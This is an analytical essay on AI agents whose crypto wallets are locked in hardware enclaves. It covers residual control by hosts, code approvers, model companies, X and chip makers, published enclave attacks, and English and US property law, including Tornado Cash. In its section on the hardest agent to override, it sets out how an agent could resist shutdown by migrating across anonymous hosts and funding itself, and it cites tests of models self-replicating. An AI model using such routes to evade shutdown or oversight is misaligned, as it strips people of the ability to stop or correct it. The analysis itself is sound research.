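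Trust was the main motive they found. One developer said that people trust agents in decentralised finance because the "private keys are held by agents, not humans", so nobody will suddenly sell off the tokens. The developer who had worked on Spore.fun asked how else people who deposit money with an agent could know that nobody had built in a back door. Others distrusted any system that concentrated power in one company. Another developer claimed that AIs won't trick people the way humans do, but this is a much weaker reason for trust, since language models can deceive people too.

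Some builders had reasons for giving up control that had little to do with theft. The creator of a social app liked the idea that an agent could keep following an agreed policy as people came and went, without anyone waking up at 3 a.m. to sign a transaction. The creator also valued being able to see an agent's votes and payments on the blockchain, but this doesn't require locking out the deployer, because a wallet's payments are public whoever holds the key.

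The participants disagreed about what a decentralised agent was. Several described it as an agent that runs without human intervention after launch and that nobody can easily edit. A manager at a finance company objected that the models and the logic connecting them usually run outside the blockchain, and that the agents interact with people through centralised platforms.

Nearly everyone in the study builds, funds or researches these systems, so the interviews are good evidence of what builders think will attract depositors. Hu and colleagues did not ask depositors themselves, and the evidence about buyers' behaviour is mixed. The finance manager said crypto users treat the money they put into such an agent as "fun tokens" and don't much mind losing it. A Spore.fun developer told Hu and Rong that the market was so hot that speculators poured money into Adam's and Eve's tokens almost as soon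 as they appeared. An attestation is unlikely to have persuaded people who buy that quickly or who expect to lose their money anyway. Credible commitment explains why a careful depositor should value the lock-out, but it may explain little of the money these agents attracted.

Hu and colleagues also found a dilemma. People want a way to stop an agent that goes wrong, because language models make mistakes and strangers can manipulate them. But if a human can stop the agent, depositors have to trust that human again, which the builders were trying to avoid. A developer at a cloud company added that putting a kill switch inside an enclave is very hard unless the builders planned for one, and that proving an agent will never start up again is also hard.

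The dilemma is less severe than it sounds, because a builder can have the power to stop an agent without the power to take its money. If Kemp could stop Magpie but could not make it pay her, she would have much less to gain from misusing the switch. She might still threaten to use it unless the depositors paid her, or bet on a fall in the price of Magpie's token and then switch Magpie off. And if the enclave held the only copy of the wallet key, stopping Magpie for good would leave the depositors' money stuck. A useful switch would therefore need a way to get the money out, such as a program, fixed before launch, that returns every deposit.

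The participants proposed compromises such as letting human "counselors" veto unusual or risky actions, or letting a group of key holders jointly freeze an agent. These would divide control among more people but not remove it. Spore.fun's automatic shutdown goes further because a rule triggers it, so nobody has to be trusted to do it. But anyone rich enough to hold down the token's price could trigger the rule on purpose. The agent's money then goes to the communal treasury, so depositors would also need to know who controls that treasury.

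### Enclaves in 2026

Few builders have followed Spore.fun's example. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), a survey of AI agents and blockchains, finds that enclaves are mostly used with agents that only analyse data and give advice, to prove that a service ran the advertised model. Agents that issue tokens and fund themselves are among the rarest types in the survey.

Many newer designs keep the user in control and restrict the agent. *AESP* (2026) derives each agent's key from a person's master key. The agent can request a payment but cannot reach the key or change the spending rules, so a hijacker is bound by the same rules. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) describes a similar use of wallets from the company Privy. The user gives the agent a temporary key with a spending limit and must prove their identity again to change the terms.

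Enclaves can also serve the user. *Key Management for Autonomous AI Agents with Crypto Wallets*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, considers a user who gives an agent a private key and wants the key to stay safe even if someone breaks into the server. The enclave locks out the intruder and the hosting company, but the user supplied the key and can keep a copy. Freysa has also moved towards serving users. CoinMarketCap's *What is Freysa (FAI)?* describes its plan for "digital twins" that manage money for their owners.

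An April 2026 proposal for a Bitcoin wallet, *tee hardened autonomous agent wallet with simplicity pre execution*, falls somewhere in between. The agent's key is in an Amazon enclave, but if the enclave fails, a group of human administrators can take over after 144 blocks, or about 24 hours, so the money isn't stranded. Depositors have to trust that enough of the administrators won't conspire, but they don't have to trust that any particular one is honest.

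Other builders still want to lock the operator out. In *Sovereign Identity*, OpenAgents promises "an agent whose key you cannot take". Instead of relying on an enclave to hold the whole key, the system would split it into shares, typically three. Any two shares could produce a signature without assembling the complete key, so an operator with one share could not sign alone. OpenAgents' documentation describes this as a plan. The design also includes guardian keys for recovery, so a lot would depend on the guardians.

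EigenCloud's *Five AI Agents That Can Prove They're Honest* presents agents that run in enclaves so that not even the machine's operator can see or alter what they do. In one demonstration, two agents bargain while their strategies stay secret, and a program on a blockchain then settles the deal. Locking out the operator benefits users directly, because an operator who could read both strategies could sell one side's secrets to the other. However, these agents have a specific job and do not need to outlive the people who launched them.

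Locking out a deployer has also become much easier. tee_hee_he's makers had to assemble most of the components themselves. With *Secure AI Agent*, a template for Phala's service, a programmer can now use a couple of commands to launch an agent whose wallet key is derived in the enclave. Buyers may still struggle to find out what they are getting. *Decentralized Key Management*, from Oasis, a company that sells such systems, says that several popular finance agents do not fully specify how they generate and store their keys.

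A public register of attestations would help. ERC-8004, an Ethereum standard for finding agents and checking their reputations, provides for a registry where outside parties can record checks they have made on an agent, such as verifying its enclave. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) counted more than 170,000 agents registered under the standard on three blockchains by May 13, 2026, but found no confirmed launch of the registry for those checks.

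## Who can still stop, change or starve a locked agent

An attestation shows which program is running in an enclave, but not who could switch that program off, replace it or withhold something it needs. Residual control is any such power that a person or company keeps after the lock-out. The pessimist's first premise, that the hardware excludes every human, implies that no one has residual control.

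Someone with residual control over Magpie might be able to stop it, alter its behaviour, post in its name or take its money. Different people often hold these powers. The company that rents out the server can stop Magpie but can't spend its ether, while X can give Magpie's account to somebody else but can't stop the program. The trader who lost $60,000 cares most about who can get at the money, whereas the next potential victim cares more about who can stop the offers.

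### Acting alone and being impossible to override

Builders who call an agent autonomous often don't say whether they mean that it acts without instructions or that nobody can stop it. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* separates the two. An agent has intelligence autonomy if it acts on its own perception and learning instead of following fixed rules. It has execution autonomy if outsiders cannot tamper with it, censor it or shut it down. A wallet adds to neither, because it only automates payments, which software can also make through ordinary financial companies.

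Execution autonomy is close to what Hu and Rong call sovereignty, by which they mean that in practice no one can unilaterally end a system's existence. A program on Ethereum that pays out a fixed sum every month makes almost no decisions, but it may be impossible to stop, so it can be sovereign without being very autonomous. An agent that runs a sophisticated trading strategy on an ordinary cloud server is more autonomous but not sovereign, because the cloud company can delete it at any moment.

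This definition is weaker than the pessimist's premise that not even a group can end the agent. Under the definition, an agent counts as sovereign if five people could end it together but none of them could do so alone, and Hu and Rong suggest that coordinated groups might be able to do what individuals cannot. The definition also concerns only the agent's continued existence, so an agent that nobody can end may still lose its X account.

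Sovereignty comes in degrees. Hu and Rong call this degree infrastructural hardness, meaning how strongly the technology under an agent resists intervention, termination or collapse. An agent is harder to override if many machines in different places run it, if it alone holds its keys, and if changing the rules requires wide agreement. It is also harder to override if it can keep running after losing any one provider, if nobody can modify its code after launch, and if earlier choices limit later changes.

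Hu and Rong offer no way to measure or weigh these properties, but they observe that a failure at any layer can stop the agent. This suggests that the agent's weakest dependency matters more than its average hardness. If an agent runs on a thousand machines but one person can approve a new version of its code, that person can still change or end it.

### Spore.fun's kill switch

Hu and Rong's main example of a hard-to-override system is Spore.fun. In 2026 they wrote that even its original developers could not terminate the agents or access their private keys. But in their 2025 case study, they wrote that the developers could terminate any agent at will with a "killswitch". These statements can't both be true of the same system at the same time.

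In a third account, the developer who told Hu and colleagues about the switch said the server automatically stopped running an agent whose market value had fallen for two weeks.

There may have been only an automatic switch, which the case study described loosely, or there may have been a manual one as well. The developers may instead have given up a manual switch between the two papers, though the 2026 paper reports no such change and discusses kill switches only in general terms. The deaths of the thirteen descendants don't show which explanation is right, because the automatic rule could have ended all of them.

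The case study is probably right about early 2025. Hu and Rong interviewed two of the core developers for it, and the developers were patching the launch process during those months, so they evidently had some access to the system. The automatic switch also seems to have worked through the server that ran the agents, so whoever controlled that server's software could presumably have stopped an agent for some other reason.

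An attestation's measurement covers only what runs in the enclave. If the builders put a kill switch inside the agent's own program, a reader of the published code could find it. The measurement would not help find a switch in the software that starts and stops enclaves from outside.

### Whoever can approve new code

Whoever can replace a locked agent's program has the most complete control that remains over it, because the new program can do anything with the agent's money and accounts.

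This power often comes from a sensible precaution against hardware failure. If an agent's wallet key exists in only one enclave, the key is lost when that machine breaks. Builders can avoid this with a key service, which runs in its own enclaves and can regenerate the key. The service releases the key to an enclave only after checking that the measurement in its attestation is on an approved list. Whoever can edit that list therefore decides which programs may spend the agent's money.

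Suppose Kemp alone can edit Magpie's list. She writes a new version of Magpie that sends its whole balance to her, adds that version's measurement to the list and starts it in a fresh enclave. The key service releases the key to the new version, which empties the wallet without Kemp ever seeing the key. She could also end Magpie more quietly by removing every program from the list, so that Magpie could not get its key back after the next restart.

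An attestation would not have warned anybody in time. The old program's attestation correctly showed that an honest program was running, but it could not show what Kemp would approve next. The new program's attestation would have a different measurement, but the money would be gone before anybody noticed. A compulsory one-week delay between approving a program and giving it the key would help more, as long as the list of approved programs was public and depositors could withdraw.

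Spore.fun's key management system could put updates to a vote on the blockchain, but a few people may still end up making the decision. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* notes that in organisations run by blockchain votes, people can buy votes and few members take part, so a minority can gain control. Many of these organisations also have a security council, a small group of key holders who can overturn a vote. Kemp might truthfully say that a community governs Magpie even if she and four friends sit on its council and can overturn the community's votes.

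A builder can also remove the power to update the agent altogether. That stops anyone from slipping in a dishonest version, but it also makes honest mistakes permanent. If a programming error kept Magpie from delivering the tokens it offered, it would go on offering them.

### The host

Whoever runs the server can cut the power, as tee_hee_he's makers acknowledged. One developer told Hu and colleagues that a stranger had launched the token associated with the developer's agent, "but we control its liveliness".

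A host can do much more to an agent that has no enclave. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) assumes a dishonest host who may swap the model, tamper with what the agent reads, invent outputs, suppress real ones or publish only a favourable selection. The paper reports that developers have impersonated their own agents for financial gain, and that others allegedly manipulated an agent's output to advertise tokens or approve salaries.

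Most platforms marketed for autonomous agents do little to prevent operators from controlling their agents. Grigor and colleagues compared seven platforms and found that four left the operator in control of the agent's execution. The other three offered partial protection, such as optional enclaves. The pessimist's argument does not apply to an ordinary agent on one of the first four, because the operator can stop it, change it, speak for it and probably spend its money.

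A working enclave stops the host from rewriting the program or forging its output, but the host can still delay or block messages. Suppose Magpie decides to sell its ether before an expected fall in price. Its host can't change the order but can hold it back for an hour, so Magpie sells at a worse price. If the design allows several copies of an agent to run at once, a host could also let each copy decide and pass on only the decision it prefers. That decision would come with a valid attestation, and nobody outside would see the others.

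Grigor and colleagues distinguish between proving that an output is genuine and showing that the host had no significant influence over the agent. Their system, which attaches proofs to an agent's outputs, does only the first. It does not guarantee that any output will arrive.

Followers can ask an agent for a fresh attestation. If none comes, they know something is wrong, but they can't tell from outside whether the cause is, for example, a hostile host, a broken cable or an unpaid bill.

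### The model company

An agent that rents its model depends on the model's supplier. Three of the people Hu and colleagues interviewed said that cutting off such services would deactivate an agent. One of them, a developer at a game studio, said most agents "collapse when you cut off data feeds or API access".

The model company may also be able to take the agent's money. If one of its employees replaced the model's answer with an instruction to send all the ether to a certain address, Magpie's program might obey, and the employee wouldn't need the key. A relay service such as OpenRouter, which tee_hee_he used, could tamper with answers in the same way. Builders can limit the damage by capping payments or fixing a list of permitted recipients in the program, and anyone can check the published code to see whether they have.

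The attestation would remain valid throughout. Grigor and colleagues tested a partial remedy for agents that depend on outside models. They used a notarised record of the encrypted connection to prove that a reply came from a particular company's server. The overhead was typically less than three times that of a direct call. The record would expose a host that rewrote the reply, but not misconduct by the model company, which the design assumes is honest.

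Even an honest company changes its models. It may retire the version the agent uses or train the next one to refuse certain requests. Magpie could then become more cautious or stop working without anyone touching its enclave.

### X

The case study of Spore.fun records the rules that X applied to automated accounts in 2025. An account could post at most 2,400 times a day, with further limits on each half-hour. X prohibited automated accounts from posting duplicate material or manipulating its trending topics. Accounts that used the developer interface had to keep a verified phone number on record. In April 2025, X introduced a policy against inauthentic accounts, behaviour and content that let it suspend or restrict a bot it considered manipulative.

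The daily limit is generous compared with how often these agents post. The original Spore.fun agent made 17,232 posts between January and April 2025, or about 144 a day over four full months, and tee_hee_he's half-hourly schedule comes to 48 a day.

The phone rule is more awkward for a locked agent. A program in an enclave has no phone, so a person or company has to provide the number. But a phone number can also be used to reset a password, which is why tee_hee_he's program deleted any number linked to its account. An agent handed over under the 2025 rules either deletes the number and breaks the rules, or keeps it and leaves someone outside the enclave, perhaps the deployer, with a possible way in.

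The authenticity policy gives X the most discretion. An agent that openly identifies itself as a bot might satisfy it, but X decides, and X can suspend the account without access to the enclave. Suspension could also cut off the income of an agent that depends on publicity. Spore.fun's agents attracted buyers for their tokens by posting, so an agent without an account might have struggled to pay for its server once its savings ran out.

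X could also give the account to someone else, who could then post as the agent. The agent's old attestation would still contain the account's name. Followers could detect the switch if the agent had always signed its posts with its wallet key. X could stop Magpie from advertising to new victims, but it has no power over the wallet and could not return the trader's $60,000.

### The chip maker

Intel and AMD have power over an enclave on somebody else's server because every attestation depends on their signatures. They can't log in to the enclave because, as Hu and Rong point out, the companies designed these systems to give themselves no remote access.

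*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* explains that nothing in the design stops a manufacturer from working with a spy agency to produce valid attestations for a fake enclave. This would not necessarily let them read the memory of an enclave already running, but the fake enclave could join a network of real ones, possibly without anyone noticing. If it presented Magpie's measurement to a key service, the forged attestation would pass the service's check, leaving no basis for withholding the key. The people behind the fake enclave could then take the money.

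A chip maker can also hurt an agent openly if it stops vouching for a certain chip or firmware version. Careful users will then reject attestations from machines that use it. A service that holds the agent's keys may also refuse to release them to those machines, and an agent that cannot move to newer hardware may then be unable to resume after its next restart.

None of the sources documents a manufacturer doing this to an agent, and a company that sells enclaves would lose a great deal if customers caught it forging attestations. The chip maker's power is a reason to doubt that the hardware locks everyone out, but it is unlikely to help Kemp.

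### Attacks on the hardware

Kemp has more to gain from flaws in the chips. In 2025, academic researchers published three attacks on enclaves, all of which require physical access to the machine. KU Leuven announced Battering RAM, which its researchers developed with British colleagues. Another team revealed WireTap at about the same time (The Hacker News, 2025). According to SecurityWeek, that team, from Purdue University and Georgia Tech, extended its work to newer machines in TEE.fail. In April 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed Fabricked, which uses only software, according to Tom's Hardware.

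The attacks affect three kinds of enclave. Intel's SGX protects a single program or part of one, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP each protect a whole virtual machine. DDR4 and DDR5 are successive generations of computer memory.

| Attack | What it affects | Cost of equipment | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP on servers with DDR4 | Under $50 | Sensitive data from protected servers |
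| WireTap | Intel SGX on servers with DDR4 | About $1,000 | A machine's attestation key, and keys to encrypted data on two blockchain networks |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX, Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP on servers with DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Attestation keys, including from fully updated Intel machines |
| Fabricked | AMD SEV-SNP | None | Full power to read and change protected memory, and forged attestations |

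The attestation keys are the most serious loss, because anyone who has one can sign false attestations. *Intel SGX seems dead for blockchain applications*, a post on the Polkadot blockchain's forum, quotes the WireTap team's explanation that an attacker can "masquerade as genuine SGX hardware" while running the code unprotected. With keys extracted through TEE.fail, an attacker could also pass Nvidia's checks for protected graphics processors while running an AI model without protection.

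SecurityWeek reported that the WireTap team obtained an attestation key within 45 minutes. The team demonstrated its attack on blockchain networks including Phala, whose machines also hosted Spore.fun. Phala uses more than one kind of enclave, so this does not show that Spore.fun's agents were exposed. A later attack, TEE.fail, worked against TDX, the kind of enclave that had protected tee_hee_he. None of these reports describes anyone robbing a working agent.

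Intel and AMD replied that they had never promised their chips would withstand such attacks. Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) lists three recent families of its Xeon server chips as affected and repeats that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no fix, for the same reason. AMD does sometimes go further than it has promised. According to its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, it released updates in December 2025 for a different flaw that also required physical access.

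A complete fix for the physical attacks would probably need new hardware. The first version of SGX protected its memory more strongly, but that approach did not suit large servers. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* explains that Intel and AMD switched to a form of encryption in which identical data produces identical encrypted data, and that TEE.fail exploits this regularity. The makers accepted the weakness in return for speed and much more protected memory. This was reasonable for their main customers, who rent machines in guarded data centres and mostly worry about intruders on the network.

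Fabricked is harder to dismiss, because a malicious host needs no equipment to use it and the enclave is meant to keep out the host's software. Chip makers can usually fix software flaws with new firmware, and an attestation normally reports the firmware version. Users of an agent on an AMD server therefore need to check that version as well as the measurement.

### When the deployer owns the server

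An attestation does not normally show who owns the machine or where it is. The certificates could look the same whether Kemp rented a server in a guarded data centre or kept one in her spare room.

If the server is in her spare room, she is locked out only as long as the chip resists physical attack. Magpie's wallet holds $90,000, and the equipment for the TEE.fail attack costs less than $1,000. She would also need considerable skill, or the money to hire someone who has it, but that is a much weaker barrier than the impossibility the builders advertised.

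Kemp could also attack before the launch if she first obtained the machine's attestation key. She could run Magpie's published program on an unprotected computer and sign a false certificate saying it was running in an enclave. She could then read the wallet key from the moment the program created it. Depositors who checked everything correctly would still believe the key was protected, because the measurement would match the published code and the signature would trace back to Intel.

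She may not need to attack the machine that runs Magpie. If Magpie gets its key from a service that accepts any genuine chip, the owner of a single compromised chip anywhere could forge an attestation with Magpie's measurement and use it to request the key.

Even if Kemp is honest, she can't prove that she has left her own server alone. Her best option is to put Magpie in a data centre run by a company that would stop her from opening the machine. The survey describes recent work that adds evidence to the attestation to show that the host is a particular registered machine in a secured data centre. Depositors then have to trust the staff of the data centre, whose owner can switch Magpie off.

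Infrastructural hardness involves a trade-off between resisting shutdown and resisting physical attack. Spreading an agent across machines owned by many strangers makes it harder for any one of them to end it, but also gives more people a chance to attack the hardware. A large cloud company can protect the machine from physical attack, but it is an obvious party to ask for a shutdown. Builders will tend to choose the strangers or the cloud company depending on whether they worry more about shutdown or theft.

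### The hardest agent to override

A program is probably hardest to stop on a blockchain, because thousands of computers run it at once. The developer at the game studio said that an agent whose logic lay entirely in blockchain programs would be hard to stop "without pausing the entire network". But running a language model there is far too expensive, because each computer has to repeat every calculation. The model has to run on an ordinary server, so the agent needs a host.

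A builder who wanted to remove as much residual control as possible could still go a long way.

| Source of residual control | How a builder could reduce it | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| People who approve new code | Fix the program and the rules for releasing keys before launch | Nobody could repair mistakes |
| The host | Have the agent rent from many independent hosts and move when one fails | Every host might refuse it, and more people could attack the hardware |
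| The model company | Run an open-weight model in an enclave | The agent would have to pay for a powerful machine |
| X | Sign every post and publish on several platforms | Each platform could remove it, and followers might not move with it |
| The chip maker and intruders | Split the wallet key among enclaves on different makers' chips | Someone who broke into enough of them could still take the money |
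| People who pay its bills | Let it earn and hold its own ether, which no issuer can freeze | It would stop when it ran out of money |

Most of the components already exist. For example, a model can now run in an enclave with little loss of speed. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* cites tests in which Nvidia's protected graphics processors slowed a small Llama model by less than 7% and a larger one hardly at all.

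The agent would also have to move between hosts. The survey cites an evaluation by Black and colleagues in which language models could do many of the tasks needed to copy themselves onto outside servers, but not the whole job, partly because they struggled with identity checks. Models have improved quickly, so the result may no longer hold. Even if it does, a human builder could write a program to move the agent before launch and choose hosts that accept cryptocurrency without asking for identification.

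No agent in the sources has reached this configuration. tee_hee_he ran on one computer and relied on an outside model. Freysa ran in enclaves that belonged to Amazon, and its committee could approve new code. Spore.fun came closest, since its agents paid for their enclaves from their own funds. Hu and Rong describe the language model as running in Phala's enclaves, which would have ended the agents' reliance on a model company, though they do not report checking an attestation. But Spore.fun's developers patched the launch process and apparently had a kill switch, and the agents still needed X to find buyers.

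The first premise is therefore false for every documented agent. The pessimist could instead use a weaker premise, that no human can move the money in Magpie's wallet, which may well be true. If Magpie has no upgrade key, limits what its model can spend and runs in a well-guarded data centre, the server company can stop it and X can silence it, but probably nobody can send the trader any ether from the wallet.

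But the weaker premise gives less support to the next step of the argument. If Kemp can still end Magpie by cancelling the server, the hardware has excluded her from the wallet but not from Magpie. The claim that an excluded person is not an owner would then apply, at most, to the wallet.

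## Whether a thing no one controls is a thing no one owns

The pessimist's second premise is that a person excluded from a thing does not own it. If the lock-out on Magpie works as well as any lock-out can, Kemp has certainly lost control of the money, but she may not have lost ownership of anything.

The premise owes some of its appeal to a loose use of the word "ownership". *Is Decentralized AI Governable?* (Hu and Rong, 2026) uses it for the capacity to alter a system's behaviour, on a scale from systems that a single person can change or shut down to systems that nobody can. The paper also distinguishes an accountability gap, in which nobody can identify a responsible person, from an incapacitation gap, in which everybody knows who is responsible but that person cannot change or stop the running system. Magpie presents at most an incapacitation gap, because everyone knows that Kemp launched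 it. Hu and Rong's scale is a sensible way to describe who can intervene in a system, but a court deciding who owns something has a different question to answer.

### Title, possession and control

Title is a right to a thing that courts will enforce against other people. Possession is physical control of a thing with the intention of keeping others away from it. A thief possesses a stolen bicycle, but the victim still has title to it.

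Nobody can physically hold a bitcoin, so English lawyers speak of control instead. According to A&O Shearman's *Law Commission final report on digital assets*, the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, uses "control" to mean the ability to use a thing and to decide who can access it.

Control is good evidence of title. A panel of judges, academics and other experts recently wrote guidance on how people control digital assets, partly to help courts identify the owners, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Publishes Report On Control Of Digital Assets* (2026). Courts would have little need for this help if controlling an asset automatically meant owning it. The Law Commission also accepts that a person who takes control of a digital asset may acquire a legal interest that ranks below someone else's title, in a passage quoted in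 Simmons & Simmons' *Crypto View*.

People often have rights in things they cannot get at. If a woman's safe jams and no locksmith can open it, the necklace inside is still hers, and a burglar who blasts it open ten years later is stealing from her. A trust fund separates rights from control on purpose. The trustees hold the legal title and decide how to invest the money, while the child who will benefit cannot spend any of it. But the child can sue the trustees if they treat the money as their own.

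The closest case to a locked wallet is the High Court's *Howells v Newport City Council* (2025), which concerned a lost key. James Howells says that in 2013 his partner took a bag of rubbish to the council tip in Newport, Wales, and that it contained, by mistake, a hard drive with the only record of the key to his 8,000 bitcoin. He sued the council for access to the drive or for the value of the bitcoin, which he put at more than £600 million. The judge assumed that his account was true but still found that he had no claim to the drive, because under a 1974 statute anything people deliver to a council's tip belongs to the council, even if they deliver it by mistake.

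The council's lawyer accepted, however, that Howells still owned the bitcoin if he had mined them and never disposed of them, although he had been unable to move them for more than eleven years. The lawyer also accepted that the council could not lawfully use the key if it found it. Because the two sides agreed on these points, the judge did not have to decide them, and the case carries less weight than a contested ruling would. But the council did not argue that Howells had lost his title along with his key, even though that argument would have undercut his demand for compensation.

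### Giving up ownership

An owner can lose title by sale, by gift or, as Howells did with his hard drive, by statute. Abandonment would better support the pessimist's argument. The owner must generally intend to give up ownership and act on that intention, for example by leaving a chair on the pavement for anyone who wants it. Losing a thing is not enough. English lawyers disagree about whether abandonment ends the owner's title at once or only when somebody else takes the thing.

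Kemp's lock-out might count as the act of abandonment, but it is poor evidence of the intention to abandon. Builders lock themselves out so that buyers will trust the agent with money, and they can do so while still hoping to profit. tee_hee_he's makers had an even weaker claim to have abandoned its X account, since they had arranged to get the password back after a week.

Nous Research described the agent as having "exclusive ownership" of its account, which sounds more like a gift than abandonment. But a gift needs a recipient who can own property, and courts do not currently treat a program as capable of owning property. If the gift fails, the property ordinarily stays with the giver.

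If Kemp explicitly renounced every right in Magpie and its money in a signed, published statement, a court might well find that she had abandoned them. But they would probably not stay ownerless for long, because there are old rules for finding a new owner.

The law gives some ownerless things to the first taker and others to the state. Nobody owns a wild animal until somebody captures it, and *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) predicts that bounty hunters will compete to capture ownerless agents in the same way, for example by paying an agent's bills and giving it new keys. In England, the Crown takes many kinds of ownerless property as *bona vacantia* (vacant goods), including whatever a company still owned when it was dissolved.

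The lock-out would keep most people from taking Magpie's ether, but a hacker who broke into the enclave could argue that the ether had belonged to nobody and was now his. A builder who wanted depositors' trust should not want hackers to have that argument. The Crown's claim would not depend on breaking in, because the Crown can have title to money that it cannot yet move.

### Who owns the parts of Magpie

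No single thing called Magpie has to have a single owner. A court would look at each part separately.

| Part | Probable owner | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Server | The hosting company, or Kemp if she bought it | Running a program on a machine does not transfer the machine |
| Program | Kemp, if she wrote it | An author keeps the copyright even if she lets everyone copy the code |
| Model weights | The company that released them, so far as anyone has rights in them | Kemp has only a licence, and it is unsettled whether copyright protects weights |
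| X account | X, subject to its contract with the user | X's terms give users a personal licence that they cannot assign |
| Wallet key | Nobody | A key is information, which is not property |
| Ether and stablecoins | Kemp, the trader or other customers | It depends on whose money went into the wallet |

The program is a fairly easy case. The judge in *Howells* said that if somebody threw a copy of a prize-winning novel into the landfill, the author would keep the copyright. Sealing a copy of Magpie's program in an enclave does not transfer Kemp's copyright either. It does not matter that she can't edit that copy, just as it does not matter that a novelist can't edit a book someone else has bought.

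Kemp never had the right to give the account away. By changing the password, Magpie's program changed who could log in, but X had not agreed to deal with a new user, so its contract is presumably still with whoever opened the account.

No one owns the key, but this does little to support the pessimist's view. The judge in *Howells* agreed that a private key is information, not property, and compared the record on the drive to a note on a piece of paper. Because a key is confidential, the law may still forbid other people to use it. And if no one owns keys, having one cannot by itself amount to owning the coins.

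The trader cares most about the coins. Magpie's wallet holds $90,000, so if all of the trader's $60,000 is still there, the other $30,000 came from elsewhere, perhaps Kemp's starting funds or other customers. The trader meant to pay, so legal title to the $60,000 probably passed. A program cannot hold title, so Kemp most likely received it.

Even then, the trader may have kept an interest in the money. The judge in *Howells* discussed a 2012 English case in which a fraudster took a power company's electronic emissions allowances and transferred them to a trading firm, which sold them. The court ruled that the fraudster acquired legal title but held the allowances on constructive trust, meaning the law treated him as a trustee for the company. The company won compensation from the trading firm because of what the firm knew. On similar reasoning, the trader could claim to be the true beneficiary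 of $60,000 in Magpie's wallet. The trader would have to trace the payment into the wallet, but the claim wouldn't depend on anyone having the key.

### Digital assets as property

All of this assumes that ether and stablecoins can be property. English judges traditionally recognised two kinds of personal property: physical things and rights enforceable in court, such as debts. Bitcoin is neither, but several judges treated it as property anyway. The UK Parliament's *Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025*, in force since December 2, 2025, supports that approach. Under its one substantive section, a thing can be the object of property rights even if it fits neither category.

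The Act does not list the assets that qualify, so judges still have to decide which do. The European Audiovisual Observatory mentions several features they look for, including whether other people can identify the thing, whether it can be transferred and whether it can be exclusively controlled. Ether in Magpie's wallet has all three. The test concerns the kind of thing ether is, so it doesn't matter that Kemp lacks exclusive control of it.

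Coins that nobody can ever move are a harder case. People sometimes "burn" tokens by sending them to an address whose private key no one knows. Harbottle & Lewis' *Digital assets* warns that someone whose tokens another person burned may have no good claim to get them back, since one of the main claims requires the victim to have kept legal title. A program can spend the ether while Magpie's server is running, but if the server broke down and the only key were lost, the ether would be in much the same position as burned tokens.

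Recognition as an owner also gives less legal protection for digital assets than for bicycles. The owner of a stolen bicycle can sue for conversion without proving that the defendant was dishonest. Mondaq's *Digital property and the limits of conversion* reports that in *Yuen v Li* (2026) the High Court struck out a conversion claim over bitcoin despite the new Act. According to DLA Piper's *The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT) report on control of digital assets* (2026), the main routes left to a claimant are restitution of property, unjust enrichment and breach of confidence.

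### Tornado Cash

The pessimist's best authority is *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024), a ruling by the Fifth Circuit, a US federal appeals court. The case concerned Tornado Cash, a service that hides where cryptocurrency came from. Tornado Cash consists of smart contracts, which are programs stored and run on a blockchain. A user might put 100 ether into a pool with other people's deposits and receive a secret password. Whoever enters the password can withdraw 100 ether to a different wallet, and observers cannot easily tell which deposit the withdrawal matches.

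The developers could originally change the pool programs, but in 2020 they held a ceremony, with more than 1,100 participants, that permanently removed this power. This left at least twenty programs that nobody could alter or delete.

North Korean hackers used Tornado Cash to launder stolen money, and in August 2022 the Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, blacklisted it. OFAC relied mainly on a 1977 statute that lets the government block property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. Six users sued, arguing among other things that Tornado Cash's unchangeable programs were not property.

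The appeals court agreed with them. Citing dictionaries and earlier cases, the judges reasoned that property is something a person can own, that ownership requires at least some dominion, and that the right to exclude others is among its most essential elements. Nobody could exclude anyone from the pool programs, and even the sanctions had not kept the North Koreans out, so the judges concluded that nobody could own them.

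The Treasury also argued that the programs were contracts, which its rules count as property. The trial judge had compared them to a vending machine, whose owner makes a standing offer to anyone with a coin. The appeals court answered that a vending machine's owner can restock, move or unplug it, but Tornado Cash's developers could do nothing to the pool programs. It reasoned that the programs were not contracts because a contract needs two parties and the user was dealing only with code.

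The Tornado Cash ruling comes close to the pessimist's premise, because the court found that people who deliberately gave up control of a program did not own it. But Tornado Cash runs on thousands of machines, while Magpie runs on one, which its host can unplug. The judges accepted that people can own smart contracts that a developer can replace or disconnect, and BCLP's *Fifth Circuit rules OFAC cannot sanction Tornado Cash* suggests that the ruling would not cover services over which an organisation keeps some control. Magpie is therefore a poor example of a thing that no one could own, although the host's power to unplug it does not make the host its owner.

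The wallet is even less like the pool programs, because Magpie's enclave keeps everybody out of it. The judges' difficulty with the pools was that nobody could stop anyone with an internet connection from using them.

The judges also did not decide that the ether in the pools was ownerless. They said that nobody could control it, but they also quoted a description of the North Koreans' deposits as "their assets" and gave money as an obvious example of something people can own. A depositor with the password could still withdraw the deposit. The ruling therefore distinguishes the code from the coins, which are what the trader wants.

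The judges were interpreting the word "property" in a sanctions statute. They did not decide whether Tornado Cash was an "entity" that the Treasury could sanction, or whether it had an "interest" in the programs. A judge deciding who owns the proceeds of a fraud would apply different rules.

*Van Loon* would be more relevant if a builder put Magpie's spending rules and its ether into an unchangeable program on the blockchain. Under that ruling, the program would probably not be property. The ether inside would be a separate question, and if the program never let anybody withdraw it, the closest comparison would again be burned tokens.

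The Treasury did not ask the Supreme Court to overturn the ruling. In March 2025 it asked the trial court to pause the case while it took Tornado Cash off the blacklist, and argued that the removal would leave the court nothing to decide. Greenbacker, Hutchison and colleagues (2025), in *A Whirlwind of Change*, thought the Treasury wanted to stay free to sanction similar services and to avoid a broader defeat. OFAC (2025) announced the removal on March 21 but kept one of the founders, Roman Semenov, on the list. The criminal cases against the founders continued.

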